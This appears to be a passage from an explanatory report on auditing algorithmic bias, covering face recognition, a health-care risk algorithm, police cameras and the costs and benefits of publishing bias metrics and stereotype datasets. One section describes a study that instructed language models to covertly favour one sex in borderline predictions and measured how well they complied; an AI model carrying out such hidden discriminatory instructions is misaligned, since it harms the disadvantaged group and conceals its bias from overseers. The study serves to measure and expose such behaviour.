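| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.8 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |
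| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |

These changes are too large to be explained by chance. The set includes about 270 darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's software went from misclassifying about 56 of them to about four. Total errors also fell, so the companies didn't close the gap by making the software worse for men.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

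In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed much as the three named companies had in 2017. This suggests that the audit led to the named companies' improvements. IBM and Microsoft both cited the audit when they announced their updates, and the biggest improvement was for the group the audit had highlighted.

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved as much as the companies in the first audit, from a worse start. The researchers picked Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so neither was a random choice. Kairos knew about the problem, and its software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. A company that updates its software regularly might also have released a better version that year without any audit.

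I find the causal claim plausible mainly because of the timing and the announcements. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less support than it seems to.

Companies may also improve only on the test. The photographs weren't public between the two audits, but the first paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM did this and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. In 2017 that software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so the 99% cutoff probably removed many of the hardest cases from that group.

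One effort to reduce bias also harmed the people whose photos it used. To get more varied training data, IBM collected faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during the US protests over racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. Campaigners and members of Congress had cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use, so the audit probably contributed, though the protests were the more immediate cause. For people at risk of wrongful arrest, these decisions may have mattered more than improvements in gender classification.

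### Official tests of face recognition

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and reducing bias in the first doesn't necessarily reduce it in the second. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face-matching algorithms for years. In 2019 it reported that most of the 189 algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. For many of the 189, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

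NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a more recent test, in which algorithms search for 858,098 visa-style photographs among 727,975 taken at borders. The test covers men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, using country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. One algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. Another algorithm's false match rate for each group was no more than three times its rate for East European women.

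The figures of 200 and 19 overstate the difference between the two groups. The database held 94,115 East Asian women but only 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had many more chances to find a lookalike. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region gives a ratio of about 60 for East Asian women and about 50 for West African women. This assumes that nearly all false matches are with people from the same group, which NIST says is roughly true in this test.

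According to NIST, some developers have reduced these gaps since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally make more errors for some groups than for others. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the top-ranked algorithms had changed but the gaps remained. By contrast, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest programs for estimating a person's age had both smaller errors and smaller gaps in a May test.

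After years of official measurement, a buyer can find an algorithm with small gaps but can't assume that a highly ranked algorithm's gaps are small. It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to the tests, because there is no comparable group of untested developers and face recognition was becoming more accurate anyway.

The tests do help a developer who wants to fix a gap, by separating two kinds of error with different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches often come from bad photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera that nobody adjusted for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, and one cause is training data with too few faces from a group. Better lighting would therefore do little for the women in the example above. (The results tables also let a reader sort algorithms by the size of the gap, in either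 direction.)

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems use software to decide which patients get extra help with complicated illnesses. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes one widely used program that favoured white patients over Black ones because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program scored the Black patients as less needy.

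*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the program's bias using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The program was badly biased when judged by health. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Judging the program by cost had hidden this bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity in health would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

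They then contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the program's inputs and training process but had it predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

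This is a striking improvement for little effort. But the 84% comes from rescoring existing records, so it doesn't measure how many patients got more care. Patients would benefit only if hospitals installed the new version and acted on its scores, and it is unclear how many did. The study is strong evidence that measurement can find a bias and lead to a remedy, but weak evidence about what happened to patients afterwards.

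### Essex Police and its cameras

In the 2024 case described earlier, police chiefs learned of a bias, tried a fairer setting and then abandoned it. Essex Police instead paused its live facial recognition, which scans crowds for people on a watchlist, when the first of two independent tests it commissioned found a bias. The force had used the cameras since August 2024 and credited them with more than 120 arrests.

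Wilding and Booth report that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others. This bias is unusual because the software worked more reliably on the disadvantaged group, which made wanted people more likely to be caught if they were Black.

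The National Physical Laboratory did the second test by running the software on footage from its earlier tests for two other forces. It also found that the software recognised Black men most often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force then asked the supplier to improve the software, and consulted an ethics committee and the police's chief scientific adviser. The adviser recommended against a threshold below 50, which would cause more false alerts, or above 55, which would miss more offenders. Essex chose 55, the lowest of three thresholds at which the laboratory had found no significant bias.

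Essex Police responded to the measurement by pausing its use of a tool it valued. It is less certain that the bias is gone, because the force relies on the supplier's word that the new software has smaller disparities and reports no new test of it. A result that isn't statistically significant may also mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference.

The force also says its records show no disparity in what happened after an alert. But those records leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed, so they can't show whether white suspects are missed more often. To check that, the force would need to know who was on the watchlist and who walked by, but it doesn't routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

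False alerts were rare in both tests, and the force says that neither study found evidence of the software "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifying people. That is a generous reading of the Cambridge results, in which four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. The researchers thought this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every actor had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 1 in 27. Six cases are too few to show how large any bias is, but they are a good reason to test again.

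### Telling people about bias

When a person makes the final decision, an organisation could warn that person about the model's bias instead of repairing the model. Experiments suggest that this helps a little. In the investment experiment described at the start, nearly half the participants chose the biased model even when it was correctly labelled unfair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Even participants who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed by it.

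Before the hiring task, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and high-status jobs. Taking the test made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. That is a useful gain for a few minutes' work, but small compared with the effect of the biased advice. The test also drew attention to participants' own associations rather than the model's, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an employer gave its recruiters the model's bias score.

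In this experiment, people who chose fairly on their own stopped doing so when a biased model advised them. This counts against the common defence that a human checks every decision, and it makes repairing the model seem safer than warning its users.

### Better scores and better treatment

A smaller gap in a test doesn't guarantee that fewer people are harmed, because the harm also depends on how an organisation uses the system. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. An algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, they get about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men.

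If the developer halves the error rate for women, the same searches return about 100 false matches for women. If the police then double the number of women in the database, or search for twice as many women, the figure goes back to about 200, though the benchmark would still show a large improvement.

In January 2026 Britain's home secretary announced a fivefold increase in the number of live facial recognition vans, to 50. If each van scans as many faces as before, software with half the false alert rate would still produce two and a half times as many false alerts.

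Wrongful arrests also depend on what officers do with a match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in that US city to officers who treated a possible match as sufficient grounds for arrest rather than a lead to investigate. Equal error rates would spread such arrests more evenly between groups, but the total would fall only if the software also made fewer mistakes or the officers investigated properly.

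None of the cases above includes a count of outcomes by group, such as arrests, loans or places in a care programme, before and after the repair. Without that count, we can't tell whether people are better off. Essex Police came closest by reviewing its own alerts and arrests, but it had no record of the people the cameras missed.

### What the repaired systems had in common

In each case where a gap shrank or an organisation changed its settings, outside researchers measured the bias and their results reached someone who could change the system. *Gender Shades* went to the companies that wrote the software, and the health-care study went to the manufacturer. Job applicants who read a published impact ratio cannot change the system it describes.

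The organisations also gave up little to make these repairs. Microsoft's software became more accurate overall, the health-care program needed only a different target, and Essex could choose a threshold that its adviser also considered operationally sensible. Police forces, by contrast, lost most of their leads under the stricter setting that chiefs tried in 2024. Three successes and one failure can't establish a rule, especially as researchers may be less likely to write up an audit that everyone ignored. Still, the pattern fits the idea that measurement works best when the bias is an oversight.

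Repeat testing also helped. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, and the problem would have looked solved if Raji and Buolamwini hadn't retested IBM's system and measured 16.97%.

None of these organisations appears to have wanted the bias. An employer who chose Model 3 because it rejects women already knows what an audit would find, so an audit could reduce the bias only if its result reached a regulator, court or customer that could make the employer stop.

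## Whether publishing bias metrics helps more than it harms

A published bias test is available to developers who want to repair their models and to the employer who wants Model 3. It is also available to people who control no model, such as regulators, journalists and rejected applicants. Much of the disagreement over publication is about what each of these people could have done without the test.

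### Arguments for publishing

Keeping bias metrics secret wouldn't stop most hostile developers. An employer, for example, can find the gap by subtracting one group's selection rate from another's in its own records. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar argument for releasing its biasing prompt, and Makovska and colleagues make one for releasing their stereotypes.

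But publications often contain more than a subtraction. In the multi-agent study, the researchers told language models to favour one sex, covertly and only in borderline cases, while predicting which students would fail a course. They then measured how well this worked:

$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

Favor Bias Strength (FBS) measures how far an instruction to favour one group shifts a model's predictions, by adding the fall in that group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers the favoured group's rate from 30% to 20% and raises the other's from 30% to 35%, FBS is 0.15. In the study, when a single model made the predictions for a mathematics course and the instruction favoured women, FBS was 0.387 for Gemini 3 and 0.088 for GPT-5.4. An employer looking for a model that discriminates on request could use those results to find Gemini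 3, and a careful employer could use them to avoid it. A competent programmer could probably repeat the test in a few days, so publishing the results saves the hostile employer some work but provides no new ability.

A second argument is that public metrics make developers more accountable. Without them, outsiders have to take a developer's word that its model is fair. In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue that some of the most influential fairness improvements came from quantitative measurements, and cite *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's work on COMPAS.

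But publishing a metric doesn't oblige developers to report it honestly. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, compare the problem to greenwashing, in which a company with a poor environmental record publicises only its favourable figures. A long list of published metrics can make such selective reporting easier, as it does for fairness hacking. They don't conclude that metrics should be secret, but they want developers to justify each one by saying what fairness means in the particular setting and then showing that the metric measures it. Outsiders can check that justification only if they can see the metric.

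Supporters also argue that bias persists when nobody measures it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that the health-care program that underrated Black patients' needs had been in use since at least 2013, six years before the study that exposed it. Several benchmarks rely on US categories that leave out veterans and people displaced within their own country, so these groups get little attention. When Makovska and colleagues tested six models in Ukrainian, four preferred stereotyped sentences about at least one of these groups. The same models' English scores were mostly balanced, so someone who tested only in English could have missed this bias.

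This argument supports measuring bias but not necessarily publishing the metrics, because a company can measure in private. It's also hard to know how often bias persists, because we only know of cases that somebody measured. But a company is unlikely to test for a prejudice it has never heard of, and a public dataset can bring that prejudice to its attention.

### Arguments against publishing

A collection of stereotypes is more useful to a misuser than the formula for a bias metric. *StereoDetect* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting stereotypes, acknowledges that malicious users could turn such resources against marginalised groups. Makovska and colleagues needed only 654 sets of sentences per language to reduce models' preference for stereotypes, and a misuser could presumably use the same sentences to increase it. Their dataset also includes ratings of how serious the consequences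 would be if many people believed each stereotype, which a misuser could use to choose the most harmful stereotypes.

However, a 12-billion-parameter language model wrote the Ukrainian sentences, so a misuser could have a model write more. The list of 120 claims, which the researchers mostly drew from reports and surveys, and the human checks are harder to replace. The researchers revised 284 of the sets in response to reviewers' comments, but a misuser who wants crude prejudice does not need such careful checking. The dataset therefore probably gives misusers modest help, and more in languages with few such collections.

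Another objection is that a good fairness score can make a system look legitimate when nobody should have built it. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) makes this point with a satire about a company that uses software to select elderly people from photographs and turns them into food. The paper audits the software by the usual standards of fairness, accountability and transparency, and improves its results. If the software selects 10% of old men and 10% of old women, the statistical parity difference is zero, even though everyone selected is killed. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that can select victims according to any society's values.

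Raji and Buolamwini, who worked on the face recognition audits, warn with colleagues in *Saving Face* (2020) that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. They see this risk particularly with face recognition, where the data are sensitive and the uses are often questionable.

Keeping metrics secret, however, would only remove one way of advertising the mulching machine, and wouldn't stop anyone from building it. Measurement can also help people who want a system gone, as it did when campaigners cited *Gender Shades* in their letters about police use. Wang and colleagues accept that refusing a technology is sometimes right, and suggest that developers consider changes that would make the algorithm unnecessary. For example, courts could text defendants reminders of their court dates instead of predicting who will fail to appear and detaining them.

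A third worry is that the people who could act on a published score may not want to. Many companies choose models from an approved catalogue, and Berrayana and colleagues note that safety is only one of several criteria. British police chiefs restored the more biased threshold even though they had a good measurement and a fairer setting available. Wang and colleagues admit that profit can override such concerns and hope that customers will push back. Customer pressure could work for a chatbot, whose users can leave, but it is less likely to work for a hiring tool, because the customer is the employer rather than the applicant. For a hiring tool, publishing the score helps only if a regulator, court or journalist can put pressure on the employer.

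### Who gains more from the research

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for weighing such arguments. It compares how much a publication helps "attackers", who would misuse the research, and "defenders", who would prevent the misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Among attackers, publication therefore mostly helps those who are skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves. Defenders gain little if no good solution exists, or if the solution can't reach the systems that need it.

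Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against deciding what to publish by analogy with computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. The analogy is especially weak for bias. A browser maker usually wants to fix a security flaw and can send a patch to every user, while an employer may be using a biased hiring model deliberately, and applicants can't fix it themselves.

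Publishing a formula such as the impact ratio gives attackers almost nothing, because it only divides one group's selection rate by another's, and they could easily have devised it themselves. Well-meaning developers could have done so too, so defenders benefit mainly from having a standard. If everyone calculates the ratio in the same way, a lawyer can compare one employer's figure with another's. A less biased model of about the same accuracy is usually available, but applicants benefit only if the employer adopts it. Publication still helps more than it harms, because attackers gain so little.

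Whether to publish a test dataset is harder to judge. A dataset can take months to build, so attackers are less likely to have one already, and people who know how can easily train a model on it. Defenders can use it to test any model they can query, even if the developer won't cooperate, and they may also be able to repair the model with the same data. The risk depends heavily on what the dataset contains. A thousand stereotyped sentences can be used for training as well as testing, whereas a set of identical CVs under different names is useful mainly for testing.

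Of the four outputs, a model deliberately tuned to be biased is the hardest to justify releasing. An attacker could download and run it without understanding how the researchers trained it. Defenders can use it to check whether their tests detect a biased model, but researchers could give selected auditors access for that purpose instead of releasing it to everyone. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, what to release is a separate choice from whether to publish, so researchers can publish the paper without the model. A model tuned to be less biased is safer to release, though someone might try to invert the method.

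A leaderboard, which ranks finished models by score, takes the least skill to use. An employer who wants a biased model can pick one from the bottom without testing any, and an employer who wants to avoid bias can immediately switch to one from the top. Both gain by roughly the same amount, so whether publishing the leaderboard helps more than it harms depends on how many employers of each kind there are. It also depends on whether the ranking predicts what the models do in a real job, and current rankings often don't.

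### When publication pays

A simple model puts these considerations together. Publishing a test does more good than harm if

$$r \cdot u \cdot b > x \cdot v \cdot h$$

Here $r$ is the share of developers who would repair a bias and $x$ is the share who would exploit one. The uplift is how much a published tool raises its user's chance of succeeding, compared with not having the tool. It is $u$ for developers who want to repair a bias and $v$ for those who want to exploit one. The benefit of each successful repair is $b$, and the harm of each successful exploitation is $h$.

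In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 developers would try to repair a bias and 20 would try to exploit one. A published bias test raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points for the first group and by 10 for the second. Each repair prevents 100 unfair rejections, and each exploited bias causes 300. Publication therefore leads to 60 extra repairs and two extra cases of exploitation, which prevent 6,000 unfair rejections and cause 600, so it prevents ten times as many as it causes.

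The table gives the value of each quantity that would make the benefit and harm equal if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who would repair, $r$ | 30% | 3% |
| Uplift for repair, $u$ | 20 points | 2 points |
| Benefit per repair, $b$ | 100 people | 10 people |
| Developers who would exploit, $x$ | 2% | 20% |
| Uplift for exploitation, $v$ | 10 points | 100 points |
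| Harm per exploitation, $h$ | 300 people | 3,000 people |

A change in any one of these would have to be large to reverse the answer. An uplift of 100 points, for instance, would mean that every hostile developer succeeded with the test and none could succeed without it. But several smaller changes together can also reverse it. If 15% of developers would repair a bias, 5% would exploit one, and the uplift for exploitation were 20 points, publication would prevent 3,000 unfair rejections and cause another 3,000.

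If a test helps both kinds of developer equally, as a leaderboard might, the uplifts cancel out. Publication then does more good than harm if $r/x$ is greater than $h/b$. With the harm and benefit above, this requires more than three developers who would repair a bias for every one who would exploit it.

Nobody has measured these quantities for any real metric. The share of developers who would exploit a bias is especially uncertain, because they have good reason to hide their intentions. The share who would repair a bias can also change. In the example, 680 developers would do neither, but a regulator with a published test might persuade or force some of them to repair the bias.

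The model leaves out developers who mean no harm but stop looking for bias once they get a good score. Delobelle and colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned against treating metrics as insurance. *SAFARI* (2026) and *AfriStereo* (2025), two collections of stereotypes from African countries, both carry a warning against using them to declare a model free of bias. In the example, publication prevents a net 5,400 unfair rejections. That gain would disappear if the test led 54 of the 1,000 developers to each skip a repair that would have helped 100 people. The number of hostile developers would have to reach 200 to have the same effect. Complacency may therefore be the bigger risk, unless deliberate misuse does much more harm than assumed here.

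Repairs can also backfire, which would make $b$ negative. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe simulations of lending in which equal approval rates harmed the disadvantaged group, because lenders gave its members many loans they couldn't repay. Equalising false positive rates instead of approval rates avoided that disparity in defaults. A well-meaning lender who adopted the wrong published metric could therefore leave people worse off.

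### Withholding part of a test

Researchers can compromise by publishing some test items and keeping the rest secret. Developers can use the public items to find problems, and an auditor can use the secret ones to check whether a developer has merely trained the model to pass the public ones.

For this to work, the public and secret parts have to be different enough. If the public part contains "displaced people damage rented flats" and the secret part contains a paraphrase, a model trained on the public part will probably do well on the secret part too. Makovska and colleagues avoided this overlap in their experiment by keeping all versions of a claim together, in either the training data or the test data. Even so, the lower scores barely carried over to the models' answers to questions. A secret set of similar sentences would have made the models look repaired. It would be safer for the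 secret part to use a different kind of task as well, preferably one close to the decision the model will make.

Withholding items also makes the public test less precise. Withholding half of a 1,000-item test raises the standard error of a score near 50% from about 1.6 percentage points to about 2.2. It also does little to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can train on the public half.

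### Controlling access to stereotype data

Researchers can also restrict who gets the data. *IndoBias* (2026), a benchmark for Indonesian languages, requires users to accept an acceptable-use policy. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) describes a stricter process, in which users must first contact the researchers and state their purpose. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), which studies stereotypes in Reddit posts, rules out unrestricted release of the raw text, partly to protect the people who wrote it.

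These gates deter careless users and leave a record of who asked for the data. They won't stop a determined liar, and they do little once someone leaks a copy. In the model, they reduce $v$ mainly for people who would misuse the data if it were easy but wouldn't bother to invent a research project.

Researchers can restrict results as well as data. *IndoBias* hides the names of government institutions and presidential candidates in its figures so that readers don't take a model's negative associations out of context. It still names ethnic groups, which a stereotype could presumably harm more than it could harm a ministry. But without those names, readers couldn't tell which groups the models treat badly.

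### Suites without a single ranking

Wang and colleagues want researchers to keep fairness benchmarks but abandon fairness leaderboards. They object mainly that a single score hides conflicts between different harms. Some blind people want automatic image descriptions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene, but some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing gender. A model can't satisfy both groups, and averaging the two results would hide the conflict. Competing for first place also encourages developers to game the score, or to equalise results by making most groups worse off.

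Wang and colleagues propose suites of benchmarks that report each result separately. A university choosing a model to select scholarship winners could see whether the model takes race into account, then decide whether that fits the scholarship's purpose and complies with the law. The researchers would still allow a ranking for one well-understood use, provided its makers said which values they prioritised. Wang and colleagues admit that people like leaderboards and tend to trust the ranking whatever its caveats.

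A suite of bias tests should make false reassurance less likely, because a model would have to do well on many of them to look good overall. But it does little to stop adverse selection, because an employer who wants to reject women can sort the models by the hiring result for women and ignore the rest. Reporting each result separately may even help that employer, since an overall score could have hidden the hiring result.

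### Restrictions on independent auditors

Restrictions on attackers also affect some defenders. SHADES, a dataset of stereotypes in 16 languages, has controlled access. Outside researchers could still use it for *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), which tested whether models recognise stereotypes from particular cultures, because its terms allow this. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) extended the dataset with paraphrases and alternative stereotypes, but the new version can't be released until the owners of SHADES authorise it, so other researchers can't yet use it to check the results.

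The terms of SHADES also forbid training models on the data. This stops people who obey the terms from using it to deliberately bias models, but it also rules out the kind of repair that Makovska and colleagues attempted. *SAFARI* permits people to use it both to evaluate and to improve models, which seems a better rule.

Restrictions can hinder an auditor more than they hinder a hostile employer. The employer can use its own records, but the auditor often has none and depends on public tests. In the invented example, a gate that halved the uplift for exploitation would prevent 300 unfair rejections, but it would do more harm than good if it also cut the uplift for repair from 20 points to below 19. For a tuned model, which helps attackers far more than defenders, the gate could easily do more good than harm by the same calculation.

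A company that controls access to the test of its own product has an obvious reason to turn away critics, while a university team has little reason to. An independent gatekeeper would reduce this problem, especially if it had to answer requests by a deadline and publish its reasons for refusing, so that rejected auditors could challenge its decisions in public.
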